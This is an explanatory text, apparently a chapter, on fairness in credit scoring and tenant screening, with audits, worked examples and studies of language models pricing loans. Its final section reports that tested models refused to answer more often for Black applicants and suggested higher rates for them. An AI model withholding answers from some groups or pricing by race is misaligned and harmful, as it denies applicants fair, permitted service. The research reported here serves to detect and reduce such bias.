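Census data provide both the share of each racial group with a given surname and the racial makeup of each neighborhood. Suppose 6 in 1,000 Black Americans and 1 in 1,000 white Americans have a certain surname. In a neighborhood that is 20% Black and 80% white, multiplying each group's surname rate by its share of the neighborhood gives 0.0012 and 0.0008, so a resident with that name has a 60% chance of being Black. In a neighborhood that is 5% Black and 95% white, the chance is 24%. An auditor can count a borrower with a 24% chance of being Black as 0.24 of a Black borrower and 0.76 of a white one, or assign everyone to their most likely group.

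BISG assumes that surname and neighborhood are unrelated among people of the same race, as *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) points out. The census surname files also omit many less common minority surnames. According to *STRATA* (2025), BISG assigns the wrong group to 15.1% of people in Florida's voter records.

Misclassifying applicants' race usually makes gaps between groups look smaller than they are. Suppose a lender approves 80% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants, but 30% of the people an auditor counts as Black are white and 5% of those counted as white are Black. If these errors are unrelated to approval, the auditor will measure approval rates of 79% for white applicants and 66% for Black applicants, a gap of 13 points instead of 20.

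Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, found that BISG understated the racial gap in loan approvals by 43% among small businesses that applied through the online marketplace Lendio between 2017 and 2019. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) gives that study's rounded figures for the gap as 1.4 percentage points with BISG and 2.3 with race estimates that drew on images. BISG's errors were related to people's social and economic position, as one would expect from a method that rates a Black person in a mostly white neighborhood as probably white.

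### An audit of 79,251 loans

In *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* (since renamed *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*), Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) tested a large US online lender for this kind of mispricing, using 79,251 three-year personal loans it made in 2019. The average loan was $9,397, the average annual interest rate was 19.6%, and 11.3% of borrowers defaulted. The lender's model did not use race or sex, but the lender gave the researchers estimates of both, using BISG probabilities for race.

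The audit compared the rate of return on loans to each group. Suppose a lender makes one-year loans of $100 to 100 women and 100 men at 20% interest, and defaulters repay nothing. If 8 women default, the other 92 pay back $11,040 on the $10,000 lent, a return of 10.4%. If 12 men default, the return is only 5.6%. The difference shows that the lender charged women more relative to their risk. For loans repaid in monthly installments, the equivalent is the internal rate of return, the rate $r$ that satisfies

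$$L = \sum_{t} \frac{C_t}{(1+r)^t}$$

where $L$ is the amount lent and $C_t$ is what borrowers pay back in month $t$. Coots and colleagues added up the payments for each group as if they came from one large loan, then converted the result to an annual rate. Unlike a comparison of default rates, this test allows for the higher interest that riskier borrowers pay, which avoids the problem of inframarginality.

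The lender earned 7.7% a year on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% on loans to the other racial and ethnic groups. It earned 8.3% on loans to men and 9.1% on loans to women. The pricing errors therefore favored Black borrowers and men.

Black borrowers paid a higher average rate than white borrowers (20.2% and 19.4%), but they also defaulted more often (13.4% and 10.7%), and the extra interest didn't make up for the extra losses. Women paid almost the same average rate as men (19.6% and 19.7%), although they defaulted less often (10.5% and 11.8%).

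### Why the returns differed

The most likely cause is that the lender's model misjudged risk. The lender wouldn't disclose its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues built their own blind model from the same features. It was well calibrated for white, Asian and Hispanic borrowers and for men, but it clearly underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated the risk of women. The lender's prices showed signs of the same errors. Among borrowers who paid the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women defaulted less often than men. If the lender's scores had been calibrated for every group, these default rates should have been similar.

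They also considered whether the lender was averse to risk. A cautious lender may require higher returns on riskier loans, and this lender did set higher target returns for loans it considered riskier. Its targets were therefore higher for men than for women, and higher for Black and Hispanic borrowers than for white and Asian ones. If its risk estimates had been right, it would have earned more from Black borrowers and men. It earned less, so aversion to risk can't explain the gaps.

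Another possibility was that men and Black borrowers were better at shopping around and accepted only good offers. Among applicants from 2021 to 2023, only about 15% of those approved took a loan. The researchers estimated what the lender would have earned if every approved applicant had accepted the loan they first asked for. The estimated returns on loans to Black borrowers and men were still lower. This evidence is somewhat weaker because it uses the results of accepted loans to predict those of declined loans.

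Women might also have paid more because they were willing to, like the customers in the earlier example who don't compare offers. The test on interest rates can't rule this out, since charging women more for that reason would produce the same pattern. But the lender based its target returns on estimated losses and aimed to earn less from women than from men, so a deliberate markup for women seems unlikely.

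### What an aware model would change

When Coots and colleagues added estimated race and sex to their model, its predictions matched the observed default rates for every group. The AUC rose only from 0.665 to 0.667, which is within the margin of error, even though the new model corrected the errors that had caused women to overpay. The table shows the new model's estimated effects.

| Group | Change in approval rate (percentage points) | Change in average interest rate (percentage points) |
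|---|---|---|
| Black | −3 | +0.8 |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | about +1 | about 0 |
| Men | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| Women | +1.5 | about 0 |

Women's average rate wouldn't fall, possibly because the newly approved women would be riskier than those already approved and would pay higher rates, offsetting the lower rates for the rest.

### How far the audit's findings extend

The audit covers one lender and one type of loan, and the loans ran through the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have made default patterns unusual. But other research has found similar results. Bakker and colleagues found that credit scores understate Black borrowers' risk. *Are credit scores gender-neutral?*, a study described by Gies College of Business (2025), found that miscalibrated scores put women at a disadvantage.

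A test of returns can detect unfair prices but not unfair refusals. If a lender turned away half of its minority applicants at random and correctly priced the loans it made, its returns would look fair. The audit therefore can't show that Black applicants had a fair chance of getting a loan.

The explanation for the gaps also depends on a reconstructed model, although the pattern in the lender's actual interest rates supports that explanation. The lender had no usable estimate of race for 14.6% of borrowers or of sex for 17.0%. Using each person's most likely group instead of probabilities gave similar results. Errors in estimated race would more likely hide a gap than create one, so the true gaps may be larger. But BISG also reflects where people live, so some of the apparent difference between racial groups could be a difference between neighborhoods that the lender's features didn't capture.

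### Ignoring a trait or pricing equal risks equally

The lender could not legally have used the aware model, because basing prices on race or sex is disparate treatment. Coots and colleagues argue that the blind model's pricing gaps might also have been illegal, as disparate impact. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule published in April, rejects that argument for the law that governs personal loans. The moral disagreement is about whether a fair lender should ignore race and sex or charge everyone with the same risk the same price.

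The best argument for ignoring these traits is that people shouldn't be charged more because of what others of their race or sex do. In the earlier example, 88 of every 100 men would repay, and a lender that considers sex would charge each of them $151 more because of the other 12. A borrower can pay down a debt to get a better rate, but he can't do anything about his sex. If a group's higher risk comes from past discrimination, rates that accurately reflect that risk harm its members a second time. Women, or white borrowers, pay slightly more under blind models, but a defender of these models can argue that this is a reasonable way to share the cost.

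Leaving out race also has practical advantages. A regulator can check whether race is an input to a model far more easily than whether a lender uses race only to improve accuracy. And if a model is trained on prejudiced decisions, it could copy the prejudice more closely when it is given race than when it is not.

A woman who pays $145 extra to cover men's defaults has a real complaint even though the lender ignored her sex. Underestimating someone's risk can also harm them, since they may end up with a loan they can't repay. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covered only sex and marital status when Congress passed it in 1974, yet in the audit, a model that followed the ban on using sex overcharged women. Coots and colleagues note that such bans made sense when the main danger was the discretion of individual loan officers, but that a model can misprice a whole group without anyone intending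 it. Leaving out sex may not even keep it from affecting the decision, because other data can act as proxies for it. In *Anti-discrimination Laws, AI and Gender Bias in Fintech Lending*, Ovchinnikov (2022) argues that lenders should collect data on sex responsibly, because doing so may reduce discrimination and raise profits.

However, "the same risk" depends on what the lender knows. The 8% figure for women is an average of women with steady jobs and women without them. An aware model makes prices right on average for each sex, but it would still overcharge the safer women, and a lender could just as well divide borrowers in some other way. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't explain why prices should be right for men and women in particular. Past lending discrimination against women is a natural reason, but it also applies to Black borrowers, whose prices an aware model would have raised in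 this audit. Someone could favor using sex but not race to help disadvantaged groups, but they would be giving up the principle of equal prices for equal risks.

Better features could satisfy both sides. If women default less because their incomes are steadier, a lender that recorded how much each applicant's income varies could charge women less without knowing their sex, and give men with steady incomes the same discount. Coots and colleagues accept this in principle but don't know which features would close the gaps or whether lenders could realistically collect them.

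## Bias from use in new situations

A model that was acceptable in one place can become unfair in another, such as when a lender takes it to a market it wasn't built for. Friedman and Nissenbaum call this emergent bias, and better features would not protect the lender from it. It can happen because different people apply, because the same facts about an applicant no longer mean the same risk, or because someone uses the score to answer a different question.

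### Moving a model to another city

Let $X$ stand for an applicant's features, and let $Y=1$ if the applicant would default. The mix of cases that a model meets is

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X)$$

where $P(X)$ describes how common each kind of applicant is and $P(Y \mid X)$ is the risk for each kind. Distribution shift can affect either part. Researchers call a change in $P(X)$ alone covariate shift, and a change in $P(Y \mid X)$ concept shift.

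Suppose a lender builds a model in its home city, where 20% of applicants with a short credit history default, compared with 5% of those with a long one. These rates are the same in two groups, T and U, and one in five people in each group has a short history. With the earlier cutoff of about 14.3%, the lender refuses everyone with a short history.

The lender then opens a branch in a second city. Group U is the same there, but many members of T are recent immigrants, and 60% of T's applicants have short credit histories. The table shows what happens to T if a short history carries the same risk as in the first city, and if it doesn't.

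| | Risk with a short history | Average predicted risk in T | Average true risk in T | Good borrowers in T denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home city | 20% | 8% | 8% | 17% |
| Second city, only the applicants differ | 20% | 14% | 14% | 56% |
| Second city, a short history also means less risk | 8% | 14% | 6.8% | 59% |

If only the applicants differ, the model still estimates everyone's risk correctly, but the share of T's good borrowers that the lender denies more than triples, while the share in U stays at 17%. Whether that is unfair depends on whether fairness is judged by error rates or by calibration, the dispute described earlier.

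If people in the second city have short histories because they arrived recently, and not because they have had trouble with debt, the model overstates the risk of 60% of applicants from T by 12 percentage points. The lender then refuses customers who would have earned it an average of $440 each. Yet the share of good borrowers denied is only slightly higher than when the model was right, so error rates alone would barely distinguish the two situations.

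The lender might never find out, because its records would make the model look well calibrated. It approves only people with long histories, and 5% of them default, as the model predicted.

The line between the two kinds of shift depends on what the lender records. If it had asked how long applicants had lived in the country, it might have found that recent immigrants with short histories had an 8% risk in both cities. The move would then count as a change in who applies, but a lender that had lent to few immigrants would still have had little data to learn from.

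A change in who applies can also make predictions less accurate if the model is only an approximation. The straight-line model in the earlier example overstated group J's risk by two points on average. If everyone in J had medium debt, where the line fits badly, the model would overstate their risk by four points.

### Which kinds of fairness survive a shift

Some measures of fairness hold up better than others when a group's default rate changes. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) examines the case where the default rate changes but the characteristics of the group's defaulters, and of its borrowers who repay, do not. The paper proves that each group's error rates then stay the same, so a model that satisfied equalized odds still does. However, the groups' approval rates can drift apart even though the model hasn't changed.

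Group B from the fairness example shows why. The lender approved 36% of B's good borrowers and 4% of its defaulters, or 20 people out of 100. If a factory closed and only 30 of the 100 would now repay instead of 50, the lender would approve about 14 people, assuming the error rates stayed the same. About 79% of those 14 would repay, although their scores would still predict 90%, so calibration would fail as well.

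The assumption behind this result is doubtful in a recession, when many of the new defaulters are people with good records who have lost their jobs. They look like good borrowers, so the lender will approve a larger share of defaulters than before.

*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) calculated upper limits on how unfair a model can become when the new population differs from the old one by no more than a given amount. It found that these limits were usable on real data even when their assumptions held only approximately. A lender entering a new market can compare the new applicants' features with the old ones immediately, but it can't measure a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, the relationship between those features and repayment, until some borrowers have defaulted.

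### Evidence from models that moved

The clearest tests of how models perform in new places use census data. *Retiring Adult* (2021) trained models on data from one US state to predict people's incomes, then tested them in the other 49. Accuracy and fairness between racial groups changed unpredictably, including in models that had been adjusted to give equal opportunity in the original state. A model that passes a fairness test in one state may therefore need to be tested again in another.

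Time had a different effect from distance. When the same researchers trained models on 2014 data and tested them on later years, fairness measures were more stable than accuracy. If a lender keeps using an old model in the same market, the model may therefore lose accuracy before it becomes noticeably less fair, at least in ordinary years.

*Context matters for fairness* (2022) ran a similar test, training a logistic regression in each state and testing it in all the others. It measured how much false positive and false negative rates differed between white people and other racial groups. Overall, the single-state models did worse than one model for the whole country, and the results varied widely from state to state. This suggests that a lender planning to expand should train its model on data from borrowers in many places. The finding is weaker evidence about places that no training data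 covers, because the national model was trained on data from the states where it was tested, and a lender entering a new country would have no such data.

Neither test involved loans, and a model that predicts income may transfer to new places better or worse than one that predicts default. But the tests show that gaps in error rates between racial groups can change when a model is used in a new place, even within one country with a single currency and legal system. Lenders that use a model abroad face larger differences, such as credit bureaus that record different debts.

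Borrowers can also change what a feature means. On Prosper, a US platform where people could lend to strangers, applicants used to explain in their own words why they wanted a loan, and the writing gave lenders some information about them. *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age* took loan descriptions written before large language models, used ChatGPT to rewrite them as borrowers might, and simulated the effects on lending. The rewriting did more damage when the simulated lenders kept judging descriptions as before than when they adjusted. But if lenders adjusted by no longer trusting good writing, applicants with thin credit files who used to stand out by writing careful descriptions would probably lose that advantage.

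### Credit history as a test for tenants

A score can also go wrong when it is used to predict something new, even if the people and their risks stay the same. *Credit Scores and Inequality Across the Life Cycle* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, notes that credit scores help determine who gets housing and sometimes who gets a job. A lender wants to know whether an applicant will repay a debt, while a landlord needs to predict how much rent will go unpaid, which depends on the tenant's reliability and on who else is paying.

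In the United States, housing vouchers make this difference large. According to Cohen Milstein, a law firm that represents tenants, public housing authorities pay on average more than 73% of a voucher holder's rent directly to the landlord. At a rent of $2,000 and a 73% share, the tenant pays $540. If she paid nothing for three months, the landlord would lose $1,620, compared with $6,000 from a tenant without a voucher. A landlord who would accept a 5% chance of losing $6,000 should accept up to an 18.5% chance of losing $1,620, as long as the authority keeps paying its share. A score that ignores the voucher makes her look much riskier than she is.

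This was the central complaint in a lawsuit against SafeRent Solutions, a company that scores rental applicants. *Renter scoring firm agrees to pay $2.2 million to settle case* (Bedayn, 2024) reports that Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher, applied for an apartment in Massachusetts in the spring of 2021 and learned by email that a "third-party service" had denied her tenancy. She appealed, sending references from two landlords to show that she had paid her rent on time or early for 16 years. The management company replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the screening. She eventually found another apartment in a less desirable area for $200 more.

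Together with a local nonprofit, Louis and another Black voucher holder, Monica Douglas, sued SafeRent and the management company in May 2022. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarizes their allegations in *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*. SafeRent's score ran from 200 to 800 and relied heavily on credit and eviction records, but did not take vouchers into account. The plaintiffs said this disproportionately harmed Black and Hispanic applicants and voucher holders in general, violating Massachusetts law and the Fair Housing Act, the main federal law against housing discrimination.

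The two complaints have different remedies. Ignoring vouchers harms voucher holders of every race, and SafeRent could have fixed this by adding one feature. The plaintiffs say that relying on credit history harms Black and Hispanic voucher holders in particular, because their credit scores are lower on average for historical reasons. Adding the voucher would reduce this harm, since less of the rent would depend on the tenant, but the difference in credit scores would remain. SafeRent could argue that credit history helps predict whether tenants will pay their own share, though sixteen years of rent payments would seem to be better evidence.

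SafeRent argued that the Fair Housing Act did not apply to it because landlords made the final decisions. Both defendants also argued that the plaintiffs had not properly alleged a discriminatory effect. In July 2023, the judge allowed the housing discrimination claims against both companies to proceed but dismissed a consumer protection claim against SafeRent. At this stage, she was deciding only whether the allegations, if true, would break the law.

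The parties settled before anyone had to prove the claims. SafeRent agreed to pay up to $2.275 million, including up to $1.175 million for tenants who had lost housing because of their scores and $1.1 million for their lawyers' fees and costs. For at least five years, it will not give landlords a score for a voucher holder or recommend accepting or declining one, unless civil rights experts have validated the scoring model, but it can still provide background information. Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024) adds that landlords who ask for a score must certify that the applicant does not have a voucher.

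SafeRent said it still believed its scores complied with the law but that litigation was slow and expensive. The *Final Approval Order* (2024) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts says that the settlement is not evidence that the allegations were true. The case shows how a score can fail to measure what a landlord needs to know, but it did not establish how many tenants SafeRent's score misjudged.

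The SafeRent case is only partly an example of emergent bias. SafeRent built its score for landlords, so leaving out vouchers was partly a design choice. But the score put credit history to a new use, since lenders had recorded it to judge debts.

### How people use scores

The management company treated Louis's score as final by refusing appeals. Cohen Milstein says that landlords could not adjust the score, but SafeRent argued in its defense that they could accept a tenant whatever her score. If so, the management company could have read Louis's references and rented to her.

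Allowing people to override scores doesn't necessarily make decisions fairer. Suppose a model refuses 100 applicants from each of two groups, all with a 16% risk of default, and loan officers may make exceptions. If they approve 30 people in one group and 10 in the other, applicants in the first group are three times as likely to get a loan despite having the same risk. An audit of the scores alone would miss this difference, because it comes from the exceptions. The exceptions might be justified if the officers had useful information that the model lacked, such as a landlord's reference, so the auditor would need to know why they made each one.

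Even well-informed professionals may correct very little, as happened when doctors reviewed the hospital software's recommendations.

The Covid-19 pandemic showed how some lenders respond when they have reason to doubt their models. *Models behaving badly*, published in the Review of Finance, examines financial technology companies that lent through an online platform. When the pandemic began, demand for loans rose and applicants' credit quality improved, but in the second half of March the number of loan offers fell to less than a tenth of its peak. Many lenders stopped operating on the platform. The terms they offered had barely depended on an applicant's exposure to the pandemic, and there was no sign that they had moved credit from people with low scores to people with high ones.

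The study concludes that these lenders kept using their existing models until they recognized that the models no longer worked, and then stopped lending. They don't seem to have made many adjustments before stopping, such as asking for recent proof of income. Traditional banks continued to lend. The study did not compare groups defined by race or sex, but a sudden halt is likely to do more harm to people who can't easily borrow from a bank.

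Banks are letting AI tools score business borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026). Without a rule on when to override a score, one employee may follow every score while another makes exceptions for customers they like.

### When lenders share the same errors

An applicant whom one lender wrongly refuses can usually try another, but this helps less if the lenders tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 1,000 people who would repay a loan and 1,000 who would default each apply to three lenders. Each lender refuses 20% of those who would repay and approves 20% of those who would default.

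| | Lenders' errors are independent | Lenders make identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals in total | 600 | 600 |
| Good borrowers whom all three refuse | 8 | 200 |
| Defaulters whom at least one approves | 488 | 200 |

The lenders are equally accurate in both cases, but one in five good borrowers ends up without an offer when the lenders make identical errors, compared with hardly any when the errors are independent. However, identical errors also give people who would default fewer chances to find a lender that misjudges them, which is good for lenders and spares those people debts they couldn't pay.

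Algorithmic monoculture is the use of one algorithm by many decision makers. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani 2022) tested whether sharing components makes the same people lose out repeatedly. Sharing training data reliably had this effect, which was generally larger for individuals than for groups such as races. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects that depended on how developers adapted it. The result for training data matters most for lending, because competing lenders often buy credit records from the same few bureaus. An error or gap in a credit file can therefore affect a person's applications to several lenders, even if each lender has built its own model.

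Measuring this outside the laboratory is difficult. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) studied employers that screened applicants with models from one vendor, pymetrics. It compared how often every employer rejected the same applicant with how often that would happen if each employer chose whom to reject at random. Very few people had applied to different employers that used exactly the same model, so the effects of sharing an identical model were limited. The same comparison would need careful interpretation for loans, because someone who really can't repay should expect every lender to refuse.

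Theorists disagree about whether monoculture is bad overall. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that when everyone adopts the same algorithm, their decisions can become worse as a whole, even if the algorithm is more accurate than any they would otherwise use. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, found that monoculture also has advantages, such as making outcomes depend less on how many applications someone submits. In the example above, a good borrower who applies to one lender has an 80% chance of approval. Applying to all three raises this to over 99% if the lenders' errors are independent, but doesn't help if they are identical. Independent errors therefore favor people with the time and knowledge to keep applying.

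*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) casts doubt on the claim that monoculture, or reliance on a single algorithm, makes systematic exclusion more likely. It also finds that a single algorithm may reduce people's control over their own prospects by making it harder to work toward a better result, but may also increase that control by being easier to game.

### What shared errors do to prices

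An applicant refused by a cheap lender may still get a loan from an expensive one, so the harm can be a higher borrowing cost rather than a refusal. *Credit Markets with New Screening Technologies* (Farboodi, Kondor and Kurlat, 2026) examines this with a mathematical model of a credit market, in which borrowers differ in whether they will repay and in their "opacity", or how hard it is to tell whether they will. *Lending models that make similar mistakes can reshape borrowing costs* (Nordqvist, 2026) gives the example of a young business with irregular but genuine income, which could be a good borrower and still be opaque.

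Farboodi, Kondor and Kurlat (2025), in *Equilibrium Spillover of Big Data*, a preliminary paper on the same kind of market, give a formula for shared errors. A lender with precision $\alpha$ recognizes a good borrower with opacity $\omega$ if

$$\omega < \beta + \alpha(1-\beta)$$

All three quantities lie between 0 and 1. A higher $\beta$ means that lenders' mistakes are more often wrongful approvals than wrongful refusals. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5 and good borrowers are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in opacity. A lender with a precision of 0.4 then wrongly refuses 30% of good borrowers, and one with a precision of 0.8 wrongly refuses 10%. The less precise lender refuses every good borrower the more precise one refuses, so both refuse the same 10%. If their errors were independent, both would refuse only 3%.

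Interest rates in the model rise smoothly from one lender to the next when errors are independent, but the market splits into three parts when errors are shared. Some lenders do basic screening and charge a low rate. Others pay for precise screening and charge more to borrowers who are harder to assess. The rest lend to anyone at a very high rate.

Shared errors can raise the average cost of borrowing even if they lower the rates for a given level of screening. For example, if 80 borrowers pay 10% and 20 pay 20%, the average is 12%. If both rates then fall by one point but 20 borrowers move from the cheaper lenders to the more expensive ones, the average rises to 13%.

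In this model, AI can help the most opaque borrowers by making them cheaper to assess. Some then leave the most expensive lenders, which have to lower their rates for those who remain. Sharing data about borrowers who are already easy to assess is less certain to help, because in the 2025 paper the effect on the most opaque borrowers depends on whom the new lenders attract. If the new lenders mistakenly take on many bad borrowers who look good, the remaining pool improves and its interest rate falls, but if they mainly attract good borrowers, the pool gets worse and its rate rises.

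The 2026 paper presents a theory of what happens if errors overlap in a particular way. It doesn't measure how much they overlap in practice or whether AI has increased the overlap, and it doesn't show that any real lender has overcharged anyone. It also doesn't show that people are shut out of borrowing, because every borrower in the main version of the model eventually gets a loan.

Opacity is also not a protected characteristic, so this theory accounts for algorithmic bias only if opacity is more common in some groups than others. Blattner and Nelson provide some evidence of this, finding that minority mortgage applicants more often have thin credit files. If thin files make people opaque to every lender at once, good borrowers from minority groups would end up at the expensive lenders more often than equally good borrowers from other groups.

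### Who is responsible

SafeRent said that landlords made the decisions, while the management company told Louis that it couldn't override the screening. If both positions were accepted, an applicant would have nobody to complain to. The judge let the case proceed against both companies. Under the settlement, SafeRent must also teach landlords about the limits of its scores.

The argument for holding the seller responsible is that it knows how it built and tested the model and can see results from many customers. A landlord with 40 applicants a year, five of them with vouchers, has too few to notice a pattern. The seller can also fix the problem once for all its customers.

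The buyer knows things that the seller doesn't, such as who is applying and what the score will decide. If a landlord secretly used a score that a company sold only for loans, it would be hard to blame the seller. But if the seller knew that many of its customers were landlords, a contract clause limiting the score to loans would be a weak excuse, because the seller could have predicted the misuse and would be profiting from it. A bank that uses a model in a new country without testing it there is mainly at fault, unless the seller told it the model would work anywhere.

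It is harder to assign responsibility for errors that lenders share. In the example of three lenders with identical errors, no lender could tell from its own records that 200 good borrowers couldn't get a loan anywhere. A credit bureau or regulator that could compare decisions across lenders would be more likely to notice, although it would still have to find out which rejected applicants would have repaid.

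## Language models asked to judge loan applications

Anyone can paste a loan application into a large language model (LLM) and ask whether to approve it, although LLMs are not built to predict who will repay a loan. An LLM used this way can combine bias from its training data, its design and its use in a new situation.

An LLM first learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. For each token, the penalty for a poor prediction is

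$$-\ln P(\text{next token} \mid \text{preceding text})$$

A conventional credit model is similarly penalized for wrong predictions, but its predictions are checked against whether borrowers defaulted, while an LLM's are checked against what a writer wrote next. If a web page describes a bank turning down a Black applicant, training rewards the model for predicting the author's next words, whether or not the bank was right. Training text contains prejudice and records of past discrimination, but it also contains laws against discrimination, as Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*.

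Developers then adjust the model toward answers that people rate highly. This discourages openly prejudiced replies, but the raters judge whether an answer sounds right without knowing whether borrowers repaid their loans. The result resembles label bias, because the model learns from what people said about borrowers rather than from repayment records. Using it to approve loans is also an extreme case of distribution shift, since few of the texts it learned from resemble a loan file.

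In prompts that did not mention race, Bowen and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo, a 2024 model from OpenAI, to suggest interest rates for 1,000 real mortgages. Its suggestions predicted which borrowers would fall behind on payments better than the lenders' own markups did, but they added almost no predictive power once the researchers accounted for credit scores. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, note that LLMs usually perform worse than established credit models on structured data such as incomes and debts.

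### The paired test

Most studies of LLM lending use a paired test, in which researchers submit the same application twice and change only the detail that signals the applicant's race. The method comes from research on employers, such as a 2004 study in which the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictional résumés under names common among Black or white Americans. An LLM is easier to test than an employer because researchers can clear its memory between the two applications.

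Suppose a model sees 1,000 pairs. It approves 70 applicants only when they appear to be white and 30 only when they appear to be Black, and it treats both versions alike in the other 900 pairs. The gap in approval rates is

$$\frac{70-30}{1{,}000} = 4 \text{ percentage points}$$

McNemar's test, the usual check for chance, uses only the 100 pairs with different decisions. If race made no difference, these pairs should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 70 to 30 would occur less than once in 10,000 tries.

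Both versions describe the same finances, so the test avoids the problem of inframarginality and doesn't require repayment records. But it doesn't show whether either decision was correct, and it misses any disparity that comes from the finances themselves, such as lower credit scores in one group. The signal may also convey more than race, since a name can suggest social class and a neighborhood can suggest what a house will be worth.

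### Denials and interest rates in eight models

In the August 2025 version of their study, Bowen and colleagues took 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022. They made six versions of each application by labeling the applicant Black or white and assigning a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. They then asked eight leading language models from 2023 and 2024 whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

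| Model | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Extra interest for Black applicants (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 74% | 42% | 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 90% | 82% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4 | 87% | 87% | 0.09 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96% | 87% | 0.35 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 97% | 96% | 0.19 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84% | 74% | 0.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 0.07 |
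| Llama 3 70B | 99% | 99% | 0.24 |

All eight models suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants than for white applicants, including the three with no meaningful gap in approvals. Claude 3 Opus often declined to answer, giving a usable reply for 74% of Black applicants and nearly all white ones. A system built on it might therefore have delayed Black applicants even when it did not reject them.

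GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers studied most closely, approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than white applicants. Lowering a white applicant's credit score by about 120 points would have had the same effect. The gap was wider for weaker applications. At a credit score of 654, it was 13.3 percentage points for approvals and about 0.47 percentage points for interest rates. That difference in interest would add roughly $35,700 to the cost of an average 30-year mortgage.

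Real lenders would not normally tell a model an applicant's race, so Bowen and colleagues also tested less direct signals. When applicants had distinctively Black or white names, the approval gap fell to 1.3 points and the interest gap to 0.10. When the applications instead named the city in each state with the largest or smallest share of Black residents, the interest gap was 0.06 points and the approval gap was too small to distinguish from chance. The gaps found when race was stated therefore greatly overstate what a lender would see if it withheld race but left in names or cities.

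The researchers then added the sentence "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question. GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap disappeared and its interest gap fell from 0.35 to 0.14 points. An instruction to comply with fair lending law worked less well, removing about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest gap. The researchers tested both instructions only on GPT-4 Turbo and only with race stated outright.

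Bowen and colleagues suggest that the higher rates don't reflect real risk, because Black borrowers in their sample of 1,000 existing mortgages fell behind about as often as white borrowers with similar credit. But that sample is too small to settle the question, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. Bakker and colleagues used far more data and found that Black borrowers missed payments more often than white borrowers with the same credit score. Whether or not the higher rates reflect real risk, the paired test shows that the model used race.

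### Tracing race inside a model

In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) studied five models whose internal workings are open to inspection. They simulated 197 mortgage applicants with realistic finances and gave each model either the credit score alone or a fuller profile that included income and debts. They signaled race either by stating it or by naming the applicant's university, which was Howard (historically Black) or Brigham Young (whose students are mostly white). The table shows how many percentage points higher each model's suggested interest rate was for the Black applicant or Howard graduate.

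| Model | Score only, race stated | Score only, university | Fuller profile, race stated | Fuller profile, university |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Command R | −0.97 | −0.13 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Command R+ | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

A single figure for how biased a model is can mislead, because the result can change with the financial information in the prompt and with small changes in wording. Command R suggested much lower rates for Black applicants when a credit score was the only financial information, but higher rates when it had a fuller profile. More financial information narrowed the gap in some models and widened it in others. When the prompt contained only a credit score and the applicant's race, Mistral suggested rates 0.31 points higher for Black applicants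 if told that it was a white loan officer and 0.37 points lower if told that it was a Black one.

An LLM processes text in layers, each of which turns the text into a long list of numbers called activations. To find where race enters the calculation, Cook and Kazinnik compared the model's activations for pairs of sentences, such as "A Black man with good credit applied for a loan" and the same sentence about a white man. Subtracting one set of activations from the other leaves the effect of the changed word. The pattern common to many such differences is a direction $v$ that represents race. In Mistral, the names of the two universities produced strong and opposite readings along this direction, while the other words in the prompt produced very weak ones. This suggests that the model associated the universities with race, although they also differ in other ways, including religion.

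The same direction can be used to change the model's answers. At each layer, Cook and Kazinnik replaced the activations $h$ with

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the push. This reduced the average difference in interest rates by about a third across models and by about 70% at best. But they picked the value of $\alpha$ that worked best on the same simulated applicants, so the improvement might be smaller for new ones.

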